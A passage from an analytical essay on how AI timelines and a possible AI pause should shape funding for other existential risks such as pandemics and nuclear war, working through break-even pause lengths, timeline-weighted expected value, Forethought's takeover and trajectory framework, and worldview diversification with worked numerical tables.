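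Secret projects are harder to estimate. In November the Commerce Department proposed requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a licence before giving certain customers access to advanced chips, Business Standard reports. It also reports a federal investigation into possible chip smuggling. If the United States struggles to track chips when restricting exports to China, verifying a worldwide ban would be harder still. A secret project could also avoid much of the work by using stolen model weights, and Anthropic gave this risk as one reason for its delay.

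The danger from secret projects would probably grow over time. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods, a project could build increasingly capable models while staying under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The bill lets the new department adjust the threshold every year, but the department can't account for methods it doesn't know about. McAleese also worries about a hardware overhang, in which computing power becomes so cheap during a delay that many small groups can build superintelligence afterwards. More competitors would make the race worse, and groups with small budgets might not pay for a safety team.

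If existing models could help somebody make a pathogen, funders have reason to support better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccines, which reduce the risk from AI misuse as well as ordinary pandemic risk. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on finding a secret project in time.

### How long a pause keeps paying

In 2022 McAleese tried to work out whether delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer overall. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He compared this with the state risks, which by Ord's estimates add about 0.003% a year. By these figures, waiting a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. On that comparison alone, he thought humanity could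 wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

Transition risks from other technologies weaken the case for a long delay to AI. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the other human-caused risks add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came early and went well, it might help humanity through those dangers. If it came late, people might have to face several of them without its help and then face the risks from AI too. McAleese still thought another year of delay might well be beneficial, but he rejected delays of hundreds of years. He preferred to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, so that delaying AI would be less dangerous.

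His estimate of one point a year is the weakest number in the analysis, and he calls it very uncertain. He also notes that alignment research becomes more useful as researchers get closer to the systems they are trying to make safe. If a pause kept those systems out of reach, a year of pause could achieve less than a year of research today. Lifland is more hopeful about what extra time can achieve. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international deal.

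A simpler calculation doesn't require guessing the gain from each year of the pause. Let *g* be the total amount by which a pause lowers the risk from AI, and let *x* be the yearly risk from everything else. The added exposure to other risks cancels the gain after roughly *g*/*x* years. If other risks total 0.05% a year and the pause cuts AI risk by one percentage point, the break-even length is 1/0.05 = 20 years. The table gives break-even lengths for other values of *g* and *x*.

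| Yearly risk from other causes | Pause cuts AI risk by 0.5 points | By 1 point | By 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (McAleese's state risks) | 170 years | 330 years | 1,700 years |
| 0.034% (engineered pandemics, from Ord) | 15 years | 29 years | 150 years |
| 0.05% | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 0.09% (everything except AI, from Ord) | 6 years | 11 years | 56 years |
| 0.2% | 2.5 years | 5 years | 25 years |

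Any AI risk that continues during the pause belongs in *x*. If secret projects and misuse of existing models add 0.05% a year, the 20-year break-even falls to ten years. If a hardware overhang makes the eventual transition more dangerous, *g* shrinks and could become negative, in which case no pause, however long, would reduce total risk.

People who think AI is very dangerous can accept a longer pause than the table suggests, because a catastrophe during the pause makes a difference only if AI would not have caused one anyway. A pause breaks even when the chance of surviving both it and the later transition to AI equals the chance of surviving an immediate transition. When other risks are 0.05% a year and the pause cuts AI risk by one percentage point, the break-even length is about 22 years if the chance of an AI catastrophe without a pause is 10%, and about 40 years if it is 50%.

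The best length for a pause is also shorter than the break-even length, because most of the benefit may come early. Suppose the first year lowers AI risk by one point and the yearly gain then halves every five years. After about 22 years, each further year would remove less risk than the 0.05 points it adds, so the pause ought to end then, even though its total benefit would exceed the total risk it adds for more than a century.

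### Whether advocates of a pause should fund other risk work

A 20-year AI pause would leave humanity exposed to pandemics and nuclear war for 20 more years. At 0.05% a year, that adds about one percentage point of existential risk. Halving these other risks would cut the added risk by half a point and double the break-even length from 20 years to 40, where break-even is the length at which the added risk cancels the pause's benefit. It would also answer a serious objection to pausing, that people may need advanced AI to protect them from other technologies.

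But wanting a pause is different from expecting one. Take an advocate who thinks AI will arrive in five years unless a pause adds 20, and measure the value of halving the other risks from 0.05% to 0.025% a year:

| Chance of a 20-year pause | Expected reduction in existential risk before AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 points |
| 5% | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 0.375 points |

Compared with someone who rules a pause out, a pause advocate should value other risk work only about a fifth more if they give the pause a 5% chance, and three times as much if they give it a 50% chance. On the evidence available in December 2026, 5% is much easier to defend than 50%.

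The same numbers support spending on the pause itself. If a 20-year pause would cut AI risk by ten points but add one point of risk through longer exposure to other threats, raising the chance of a pause by two percentage points would reduce expected risk by 0.18 points. Halving every other existential risk would reduce it by only 0.15 points and would surely be much harder. An advocate who thinks more money could raise the odds of a treaty by that much has good reason to spend nearly all of it on getting one.

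So advocates have a special reason to fund other risk work only to the extent that they expect a long pause, and six-week delays give them very little reason to expect one. That reason would be much stronger if the United States and China began negotiating inspections of each other's data centres. Until then, the best candidates are projects that would also help to secure or survive a pause, such as crisis communication between nuclear powers and defences against pathogens that today's models could help to design.

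## Calculating the value of other risk work across timelines

A project that halves a yearly pandemic risk prevents little harm if transformative AI arrives in five years, and far more if it takes seventy-five. A funder who doesn't know which will happen can estimate what the project would achieve under each timeline and weight the results by probability. This method is called expected-value integration, and it has five steps:

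1. List a few timelines that cover the plausible range, including one in which transformative AI arrives very late or never.
2. Give each timeline a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
3. Estimate how much good the next dollar for the project would do in each timeline.
4. Multiply each estimate by its probability and add up the results.
5. Repeat this for the other projects competing for the money, and fund the one with the highest total.

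The project's value is the sum of *pᵢ* × *bᵢ* across timelines, where *pᵢ* is the probability of timeline *i* and *bᵢ* is the good that the next dollar does in that timeline. The calculation uses the next dollar because the average dollar already spent in a field has usually gone to better opportunities than those that remain. The funder should estimate *bᵢ* again after each large grant.

### An example with three timelines

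Suppose that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 5 years, a 30% chance of arriving in 20 years, and a 20% chance of not arriving for 75 years. Another risk has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any year. That is a round number, slightly above the 0.09% a year that Ord's estimates imply for everything except AI. The exposure-window formula gives the chance of catastrophe before AI arrives:

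| Years until transformative AI | Probability | Exposure | Probability × exposure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 11% |
| 20 | 30% | 1.98% | 0.59% | 26% |
| 75 | 20% | 7.23% | 1.45% | 63% |
| Expected total | | | 2.29% | 100% |

The least likely timeline accounts for 63% of the expected exposure. A funder who planned only for the 5-year timeline would estimate the exposure at 0.50%, less than a quarter of the expected value.

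When the yearly risk is small, exposure grows almost in proportion to time, so the average wait is a much better guide to expected exposure than the most likely wait. The average here is 23.5 years, which gives an exposure of 2.32%, very close to the correct total. But the average depends heavily on how many years "very late" represents. If the last timeline were 150 years instead of 75, the expected exposure would rise to 3.6%, even with no change to the next few decades.

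The example also puts 50% on waits of 20 years or more, whereas the forecasts of late 2026 support only about 20–40% on arrival after 2040 or never. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for the 5-, 20- and 75-year timelines, the expected exposure falls to 1.47%, still almost three times the 5-year figure. Even with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, it is 0.80%.

### How long the effect lasts

All of this exposure counts toward a project's value only if the project keeps working for 75 years, and few do. Treaties can lapse, trained staff retire and stockpiles expire. The next table keeps the original probabilities but counts only the exposure during the project's lifetime.

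| How long the project works | Expected exposure it can act on | Share from the 75-year timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.50% | 20% |
| 10 years | 0.75% | 27% |
| 20 years | 1.24% | 32% |
| Until AI arrives | 2.29% | 63% |

If the effect lasts only ten years, the project does no more good in the 75-year timeline than in the 20-year one, and the total is a third of what it was. If it lasts five years, AI timelines hardly matter, because the project does the same good in all three.

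Reusable respirators fall in the middle. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that one type keeps for 20 years in storage. A stockpile bought today would therefore protect people throughout the 20-year timeline, but covering 75 years would take three replacements. The funder should count those later purchases as separate projects with their own costs.

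Slow projects can keep most of their value. A project that needs five years of preparation achieves nothing in the most likely timeline, but if it then works until AI arrives, it can still act on 1.79 of the 2.29 percentage points, a loss of only 22%. If it works for ten years after a five-year start, it loses about a third. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord suggested a similar range, estimating that the chance of AI arriving first might reduce the value of a five-year project by between a fifth and a half. That loss would easily be worth accepting if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

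### Whether the work can wait

Adding up the exposure still overstates the case for spending today, because it credits today's project with protection a funder could buy later.

Suppose that permanent protection costs the same now as it will in five years. A funder who waits gives up the first five years of protection, worth 0.50 points in every timeline, but can still get the remaining 1.79 points. There is also a 50% chance that AI will have arrived by then, which on the cut-off assumption ends the risk and saves the funder the whole cost. On average, buying now therefore costs half the full price more than waiting and adds 0.50 points of protection. This extra spending buys one point per full price, less than half the 2.29 points given by the simple sum.

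The answer changes if the price rises. If the same protection costs twice as much in five years, a funder who waits has a 50% chance of paying double, so the expected cost of waiting equals today's price. Buying now is then clearly better, because it also covers the first five years. The choice therefore depends heavily on how expensive it is to rebuild a field that has closed.

Someone who believes in short timelines can accept the three-timeline table and still put little into other risks today, on the grounds that most of the exposure in the 75-year timeline can be left to funders in the 2030s and later. This argument is strong for masks, which a factory can make in 2035, but weaker for work that requires decades of building trust or training people.

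### Comparing the result with AI work

The last step is to compare the project with the best use of the same money in AI. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the next $10 million would reduce existential risk, in chances per million. In this example, the pandemic project prevents 3 in 1,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen while it is working. AI work does the most good in the 5-year timeline and the least in the 75-year one.

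| Next $10 million | AI in 5 years | AI in 20 years | AI in 75 years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 40 | 10 | 64 |
| Pandemic project that works until AI arrives | 15 | 59 | 217 | 69 |
| Pandemic project that works for ten years | 15 | 30 | 30 | 22 |

A funder who considered only the 5-year timeline would find AI safety almost seven times as valuable as either pandemic project. Across all three timelines, AI safety is slightly less valuable than the lasting pandemic project and about three times as valuable as the ten-year one. The ranking depends as much on how long the work lasts as on the AI timelines.

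In the AI row, the 5-year timeline accounts for 50 of the 64 expected points. People who work on AI can therefore reasonably concentrate on early arrival, since they would miss less than a quarter of the value by ignoring the other two timelines.

### The leverage argument for short timelines

Those invented AI numbers are based on the assumption that leverage, the good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true, is much higher on short timelines. The leading comment under Ord's *Broad timelines* defends this assumption.

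The commenter's first reason is that AI work is more neglected if timelines are short. If AI arrives in three years, the people preparing for it now are a large share of everyone who ever will, but if it arrives in thirty, their contribution will be a small part of the total because governments and universities will probably have done much of the work by then.

It is also easier to prepare for the right problems if timelines are short. A researcher preparing for 2029 can test ideas on models much like the ones that will matter and talk to the companies and officials likely to be in charge, while one preparing for 2050 has to guess what the models will be like and who will be in charge. The commenter adds that people tend to think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems.

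The commenter also considers early arrival more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. This is partly arithmetic, since work can lower a 2% risk by at most two percentage points. But if catastrophe were almost certain, one more research team might make hardly any difference. The commenter concedes that the point depends on how large one thinks the risk is.

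Finally, the commenter expects that work aimed at short timelines will mostly still be useful if AI takes longer, but that work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. If so, a funder who prepares for early arrival also gets some benefit if AI arrives later.

These are good reasons to put AI work on a short schedule. They don't make a pandemic project more effective when AI comes soon, and if the project lasts, its leverage is highest when AI comes late. A possible exception is that biosecurity may be least prepared in the next few years if AI soon makes pathogens easier to design. In general, the leverage argument affects the case for funding work on other risks by raising the value of the AI work that a funder gives up to do so.

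### Forethought's reply

Forethought's January 2026 note accepts that short timelines are more neglected and probably carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But it argues that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the world would be afterward, which may depend on when AI arrives.

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and let *V* be the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best future people could achieve). With the subscript 0 for the situation without the work and 1 for the situation with it, the total good is

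*P*₁*V*₁ − *P*₀*V*₀ = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *V*₀ + *P*₁ × (*V*₁ − *V*₀)

Forethought defines takeover impact as (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *V*₀, the fall in takeover risk multiplied by how good a future without takeover would already be. Trajectory impact is *P*₁ × (*V*₁ − *V*₀), the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is an example of trajectory work. A footnote to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, applies both terms to each timeline separately.

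Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, then estimated *V* for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development, which could happen before AI is transformative. Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures to reflect and bargain well.

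| AI research fully automated by | Taylor's estimate of *V* | MacAskill's estimate of *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future would be, but both think it would be best if automation came in 2035. The future would be worth more if automation came then than if it came in 2027, by 29% on Taylor's figures and 54% on MacAskill's, which the note rounds to 30–50%. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027. The main drawback of 2027 is that rapid progress could let very few people seize power, and that of 2045 is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

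Taylor and MacAskill write that they might have ranked short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or made these guesses on another day. Taylor's four factors for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, which seems to be an arithmetic slip. Correcting it would narrow the gap between 2035 and 2045 but wouldn't affect the comparison with 2027. Taylor and MacAskill consider the concept more important than the estimates, which is fair, because comparing timelines only by how much takeover risk could be removed leaves out a factor.

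The reply is less damaging to short-timeline plans than it first appears, because Forethought deliberately leaves the probability of each timeline out of the calculation. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to early arrival and 30% to a medium timeline, and could remove the same amount of risk in either case. Even with the largest bonus in the note's range, the medium timeline has a weight of 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45, slightly less than early arrival's 0.5 × 1, or 0.50.

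### Why workers and funders get different advice

For takeover work, Forethought advises experienced people to focus on short timelines and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, partly because new organisations take time to grow. If AI develops more slowly, there may also be a long period in which funders can pay for AI systems to do human-level research under supervision, and it would be much easier to hire large numbers of these systems than of people.

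Resources can also grow during a longer wait. According to the note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be roughly two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Much of this advantage could disappear if governments took up the best opportunities in the meantime, or if the community shrank or lost interest.

Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that a new graduate and a senior government official needn't bet on the same timeline, because they have very different leverage. For trajectory work, the note tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more, mainly because takeover seems less likely if AI arrives later.

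### What the reply implies for pandemics and war

Forethought's note, like the comment it answers, is about work on AI. Its formula can be extended to other risks, because preventing a pandemic helps the long-term future only if people also avoid an AI catastrophe. If one is more likely when AI comes early, late timelines should get extra weight. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 40% in the 5-year timeline, 20% in the 20-year one and 10% in the 75-year one. Multiplying each exposure by the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe cuts the expected total from 2.29% to 1.93% and raises the 75-year timeline's share from 63% to 68%.

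Taylor and MacAskill's guesses about war, bioweapons and similar catastrophes have the opposite effect. Taylor puts the loss from them over the next century at 3% if automation comes in 2027, 4% if it comes in 2035 and 5% if it comes in 2045. MacAskill's figures are 1.5%, 3% and 4.5%. Both sets of estimates rise as automation comes later, but much more slowly than the exposure-window formula implies. The three dates are about 2, 10 and 20 years after January 2026, so a constant yearly risk would make the last exposure ten times the first.

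With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and a constant yearly risk, the 2045 timeline would account for half the expected exposure. Its share is only 35% with MacAskill's figures and 27% with Taylor's, because their estimates cover a full century, including the dangerous years around and after the arrival of advanced AI, and much of that danger doesn't depend on how long AI takes to arrive. If these estimates are right, a funder has more reason to work on pandemics and war even if AI comes soon, and less reason to describe that work as a hedge against late arrival.

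### Why a funder would split the money

Averaging value across timelines doesn't by itself lead to a mixed portfolio. In the $10 million comparison, the lasting pandemic project scored 69 and AI safety scored 64. If those values stayed the same however much the funder spent, all the money should go to the pandemic project. With a slightly more optimistic estimate for AI safety, it should all go there instead.

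The word "hedge" can mislead because an investor's reason for hedging doesn't apply to a risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the expected reduction in risk. An investor hedges because losing half a fortune hurts more than doubling it helps. For a risk-neutral funder, putting half the budget into the ten-year pandemic project for safety would only lower the expected result from 64 to 43. A decision can be good even if the funder feels like a "chump" afterwards, and Ord told Wiblin that people go wrong when they choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

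Such a funder still has a good reason to split the money if each further dollar does less good as a field grows. It should fund the better field until the next dollar there does no more good than the next dollar in the other field, and then fund both.

Suppose that at equal budgets a dollar for AI does ten times as much good as a dollar for pandemic work, and that doubling a field's budget halves the value of its next dollar. If the AI budget is *A* and the pandemic budget is *B*, the next dollar is worth 10/*A* in AI and 1/*B* in pandemic work. These values are equal when *A* is ten times *B*, so out of $1.1 billion, $1 billion should go to AI and $100 million to pandemic work. If the split were $1.05 billion and $50 million, the next dollar would do about twice as much good in pandemic work, even though AI is the more important problem.

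The pandemic share depends heavily on how quickly returns fall. If doubling a budget cut the value of its next dollar by only about 30%, the right ratio would be a hundred to one, and pandemics would get about 1% of the money instead of 9%. Nobody has measured this rate well for either field, so two funders with the same timelines and the same views of the risks could reasonably choose very different shares.

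*A* and *B* also include what everyone else spends. A foundation may be right to give nothing to pandemic work if others have already funded it so well that another dollar there is worth no more than a dollar for AI. Pandemic work can also end up underfunded if several foundations each assume that another one is paying for it.

A small donor may have no reason to diversify. A gift of $20,000 barely changes the value of the next dollar in a $50 million field, so all of it should go wherever that value is highest. Ord likewise thinks that individuals needn't each prepare for every timeline, as long as somebody is preparing for each. But if thousands of small donors respond to the same funding gap, they can overfill it, so they should check occasionally whether it still exists.

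### Cotra's judgement about biosecurity

In *Ajeya's Quick takes* in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra applied this marginal reasoning to where people should work. She put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still bet that a number of generalists working on AI safety and policy (people good at things like operations, writing and analysis) should switch to biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem, while such work was harder to find in AI outside technical safety.

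On her figures, AI is between 7 and 30 times as large a risk, or about 12 times at the midpoints. To reduce total risk by as much, a person moving to biosecurity therefore has to remove a fraction of the biological risk about 12 times as large as the fraction of AI risk they would have removed. This is possible if few enough people work in biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. If doubling the workforce halves what the next person achieves, biosecurity's smaller workforce alone would justify the move once more than about 1,200 people were working on AI risk. That threshold is lower if biosecurity's problems are also easier to solve.

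According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team believes that its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Halving a 1–3% risk would remove 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. To match that, AI work would have to remove about 2–8% of a 20–30% risk. The team is not a neutral judge of its own plan, and the comparison leaves out cost, but it shows how work on a much smaller risk could still be the better choice.

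One reader asked whether Cotra's biological estimate took AI timelines into account. She replied that she was largely relying on Snyder-Beattie, who also expects superintelligence fairly soon and had allowed for that. So a funder who used the 1–3% figure shouldn't reduce it again for a short exposure window. The argument for more biosecurity work also isn't really a hedge against long timelines. Cotra and Snyder-Beattie both expect AI to arrive early, and they still thought the field needed more workers because it was so small.

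The same reader objected that comparing percentages of risk leaves out the chance to improve a future with AI as well as prevent disaster. Cotra accepted that someone who cares about this and is suited to the work has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thought most of the generalists she had in mind worked on takeover and ordinary misuse, where the comparison is fair. She also noted that the estimate of biological risk probably leaves out misaligned AI using a pathogen as a weapon. Better biodefence would make that harder too, so counting it would narrow the gap a little.

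The estimate of biological risk is easier to dispute. Another reader said there was little evidence that biology could cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known counterexample is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules and which the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise. Nobody has made them. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10%, though not necessarily above 80%. If the total biological risk were 0.1% instead of 1–3%, AI would be 200 to 300 times as large a risk, and the AI field would need more than 20,000 people before the relative neglect of biological risk alone justified moving to it.

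Cotra's advice is about where people should work, and it doesn't follow that money should move the same way. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* describes biosecurity as having a clear plan and available funding but lacking entrepreneurial people to run large projects. It suggests that the next three to five such people who are undecided should choose biosecurity over AI. When a field has more money than its people can use, another grant may achieve little until more such people arrive, unless it pays to recruit them.

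## Reserving part of the budget for the view that AI comes late

Expected-value integration depends on the probability a funder assigns to AI arriving late, and the people who choose that probability may be those most convinced that AI is close. A funder can guard against this with a worldview bucket, a share of the budget reserved for a view it finds plausible, which someone spends as if that view were true. A bucket for late AI would keep money in pandemic and nuclear work even if nearly everyone at the foundation expected transformative AI within five years.

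### How Open Philanthropy came to split its money

Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, didn't commit all its resources to its best guess. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality or how to reason when there is little evidence, and it is often hard to tell which.

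In his clearest example, he estimates that campaigns against battery cages do roughly 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's. If chickens don't matter morally, the campaigns do no good at all. Only a narrow range of moral weights would make the two causes about equal, so a funder who averaged over the possibilities would probably give nearly everything to one of them.

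Karnofsky's case for splitting the money requires that the funder be deeply unsure which worldview it would favour after thinking more carefully, and that returns diminish strongly. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. At that rate, if one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting ten units of money into the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10, while putting one unit into each achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

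That example is a good argument for splitting the money, but splitting it doesn't require buckets. Somebody who trusted the figures could beat the equal split by combining them in one calculation. If returns keep falling at the same rate, the best division gives about 53% to the strongest worldview and 5% to each of the others, and achieves 15.7.

Karnofsky's other arguments support buckets more directly. One is that people with different values, before they knew which of them would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would put some into everyone's causes. The rich person would give up perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets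 and agree to split the winnings. Karnofsky also wanted trained staff in several fields in case the organisation changed its mind, and enough separate bets for it to judge its own record.

He left open how large each share should be. In 2018 Open Philanthropy described equal shares as a crude starting point. It planned to give more to worldviews it found more convincing, to those with more at stake if they were true, and to those with unusually good opportunities. It expected to recommend at least half of its capital for work on the long-term future. These decisions depended largely on judgement, and the foundation's donors had the final say. A later Open Philanthropy announcement still listed worldview diversification among the ideas that "remain central" to how the foundation selected causes.

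### Whether a timeline can be a worldview

A belief about when AI will arrive fits Karnofsky's definition, since it is highly debatable and favours a certain kind of giving. But Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan put AI and pandemics together under the long-term heading instead of separating them on those grounds. Open Philanthropy intended to assess grants under that heading by how much they improved the odds of a good long-term future.

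It makes sense to judge both parts of the budget by the same standard. People who disagree about whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060 can still agree exactly on how bad a pandemic would be, and they can assign a probability to each date. The correct date will also eventually be known, unless AI never arrives. By contrast, two people who disagree about the moral worth of chickens may have no common unit for comparing their aims.

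The argument from fairness is much weaker for timelines because it assumes that people differ in values that no amount of learning would change. People who disagree about timelines can bet. Those who expect AI soon could take most of the money now and promise to pay back a larger sum for pandemic work if AI hasn't arrived by 2040.

Funders can also research when advanced AI is likely to arrive. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* prioritized developing "worldview investigations", meaning research and debate about the contestable beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. A foundation that doubts its own timelines might get more from spending a few million dollars on forecasting research than from a reserve it never examines.

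However, disagreement about timelines is partly about method. Some forecasters trust a trend that has held for six years. Others distrust any argument that civilisation is about to change beyond recognition, and would need far more than a trend to believe it. Karnofsky's uncertainty was partly about method too, since he could imagine changing his mind by thinking better about the evidence he already had. Doubts about how to arrive at probabilities are hard to express as a probability. This is the best reason to treat a timeline as a worldview, and it applies more to some funders than to others.

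### The two methods in numbers

A small example shows how far the methods can differ. The numbers are invented, and they give the value of each kind of work at equal budgets:

| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| AI work | 10 | 4 |
| Work on other risks | 1 | 6 |

Suppose the good done in each field grows with the square root of its budget, so four times the money does twice as much good. For an outside funder, an 80% chance that AI comes early is at the high end of what the evidence supports as of late 2026.

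With integration, AI work has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and work on other risks has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. Because returns grow with the square root of spending, the best budgets are proportional to the squares of these values, a ratio of 77.4 to 4. Other risks therefore get 4.9% of the money.

With buckets, one manager receives 80% of the budget and spends it as if AI were certain to come soon. The ideal ratio in that world is 10² to 1², so this manager gives 1% to other risks. A second manager receives 20% and assumes that AI will come late. There the ideal ratio is 4² to 6², so 69% goes to other risks and the rest to AI. The total for other risks is

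0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 69% = 14.6%

This is about three times the share under integration, although the probabilities and the values are the same.

If the right probability of early arrival is 80%, the buckets achieve about 1.4% less than integration. If it is 40%, they achieve about 4.4% more than integration based on the mistaken 80%. For a foundation with a $1 billion budget, the first difference is equivalent to losing $28 million of its budget, and the second to adding $91 million. The buckets achieve more than integration based on 80% whenever the right probability is below about 68%.

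The gap between the methods depends on how quickly returns fall:

| How returns fall | Other risks under integration | Other risks under buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the money achieves 3.2 times as much (square root) | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Ten times the money achieves twice as much (Karnofsky's guess) | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| Each doubling of a budget halves the value of the next dollar | 18.5% | 19.3% |

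If returns fall steeply, a funder hardly needs buckets, because integration already spreads the money. The bucket share also changes much less from row to row, which is a modest advantage for a funder who doesn't know which row is right.

The result is also sensitive to the value of 4 assigned to AI work if AI comes late. Forethought notes that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understand the problem better. If AI work were worth 10 whether AI came early or late, the manager of the late bucket would give only 26% to other risks, and their total share of the budget would fall from 14.6% to 6.1%. Money reserved for late AI may therefore go to slow AI work, such as founding a new research field, rather than to pandemic work.

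### Lowering the probability instead

One objection to buckets is that a funder who thinks 80% may be too high should lower it and integrate. The buckets did better in the example only because the right probability was 40%. A funder who started with 40% would have given other risks 28% of the budget and achieved 1.4% more than the buckets did.

The reply also works for a funder who doesn't know the right probability. If the funder thinks 80% and 40% are equally likely to be right, the average is 60%, and integration at 60% gives other risks 13.5% of the budget. Buckets would do better than integration at 80% if the chance that 40% is right exceeds about 29%, but a funder who believes that has an average of at most about 68%, and should use that instead of 80%.

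A funder that has adopted a broad distribution, as Ord recommends, has already given weight to the people who expect AI to come late. If it also creates buckets, it counts their views twice. At 60%, buckets would raise the share for other risks from 13.5% to 28%.

Supporters of short timelines can add that the 80% may be too low. If the right number is 95%, the buckets achieve 3% less than integration at 80%. Forecasters have lately underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, so a reserve that guards only against late AI could protect against the less likely mistake. If the doubts are equally strong in both directions, the average stays at 80% and the best share stays at 4.9%.

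Estimates usually have more room for error on one side, though. An estimate of 95% can be too low by at most five points but too high by as many as 95. That is a reason to be suspicious of the estimate, but not a reason to reserve part of the budget, as long as the funder can act on the suspicion.

### Why a funder might fail to correct itself

The advice to lower the probability assumes that an overconfident funder can tell how overconfident it is. A funder that lowers its estimate from 95% to 80% may feel that it has corrected the problem. Others may see that it should have gone down to 60%, but either correction would feel like modesty to the funder. The record of AI forecasts gives good reason to expect large errors, but people who know that record well can still exempt their latest estimate from it.

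The bucket in the example wouldn't fix this, because its size comes from the same overconfident probability. The two buckets together give other risks 4.4% of the budget when that probability is 95%, and only 1.7% when it is 99%. To protect a funder from its own overconfidence, the share has to be set another way, such as by a rule adopted before the latest wave of excitement or by the average forecast of people outside the organisation. But a fixed share can also preserve an old mistake. A foundation that decided in 2015 to reserve half its money for late AI, and refused to reconsider, would struggle to defend that decision now.

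Group pressure is a stronger reason than individual overconfidence to reserve a fixed share of the budget. Foundations that expect AI soon tend to hire people who agree, and an employee who thinks the probability of early AI is 40% may move to 75% in a meeting where everyone else says 90%. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a forum post about careers, warns that specialists become more prone to confirmation bias and the sunk-cost fallacy. Once they have built credentials and a reputation in a field, they find it hard to leave even if they change their minds. A separate budget gives at least one employee a reason to look for evidence that AI will come late.

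That person will be biased too, since their job depends on the reserve. A programme officer for pandemics has little incentive to say that the next grant would do more good in AI. The arrangement improves decisions only if the two sides have to argue in front of somebody who can change how the budget is split.

Errors in the model itself are harder to handle. The example has only two worlds and four values, and it ignores the possibility that some AI work does harm or that pandemic risk continues after transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky imagined that one unknown worldview out of ten was really worth 1,000 and another was worth nothing. Money spread over all ten is certain to reach the one worth 1,000. A funder that puts everything into a single worldview has a one in ten chance of picking the right one, and on Karnofsky's guess about returns, the extra money only doubles what it achieves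 there. The expected result is about 200 instead of 1,000.

But this too is a calculation of expected value. If the value of pandemic work in a late world might be 2 or 10 instead of 6, with equal probability, the average is still 6 and the best share doesn't change. Model error is a reason for a larger reserve only if the neglected work is more likely to be much better than it looks than to be much worse. That might be true of pandemic work, whose value would jump if AI soon helped people design pathogens, but a funder should explain why it expects to be wrong in that direction.

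Choosing the best of many options creates a more predictable error. Suppose a funder estimates the value of ten causes, each really worth 1, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest estimate will on average be about 1.46, so the cause it picks will look almost 50% better than it is. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. In the AI example, if AI work in an early world is worth 7 instead of the estimated 10, other risks should get 8.9% of the budget under integration instead of 4.9%.

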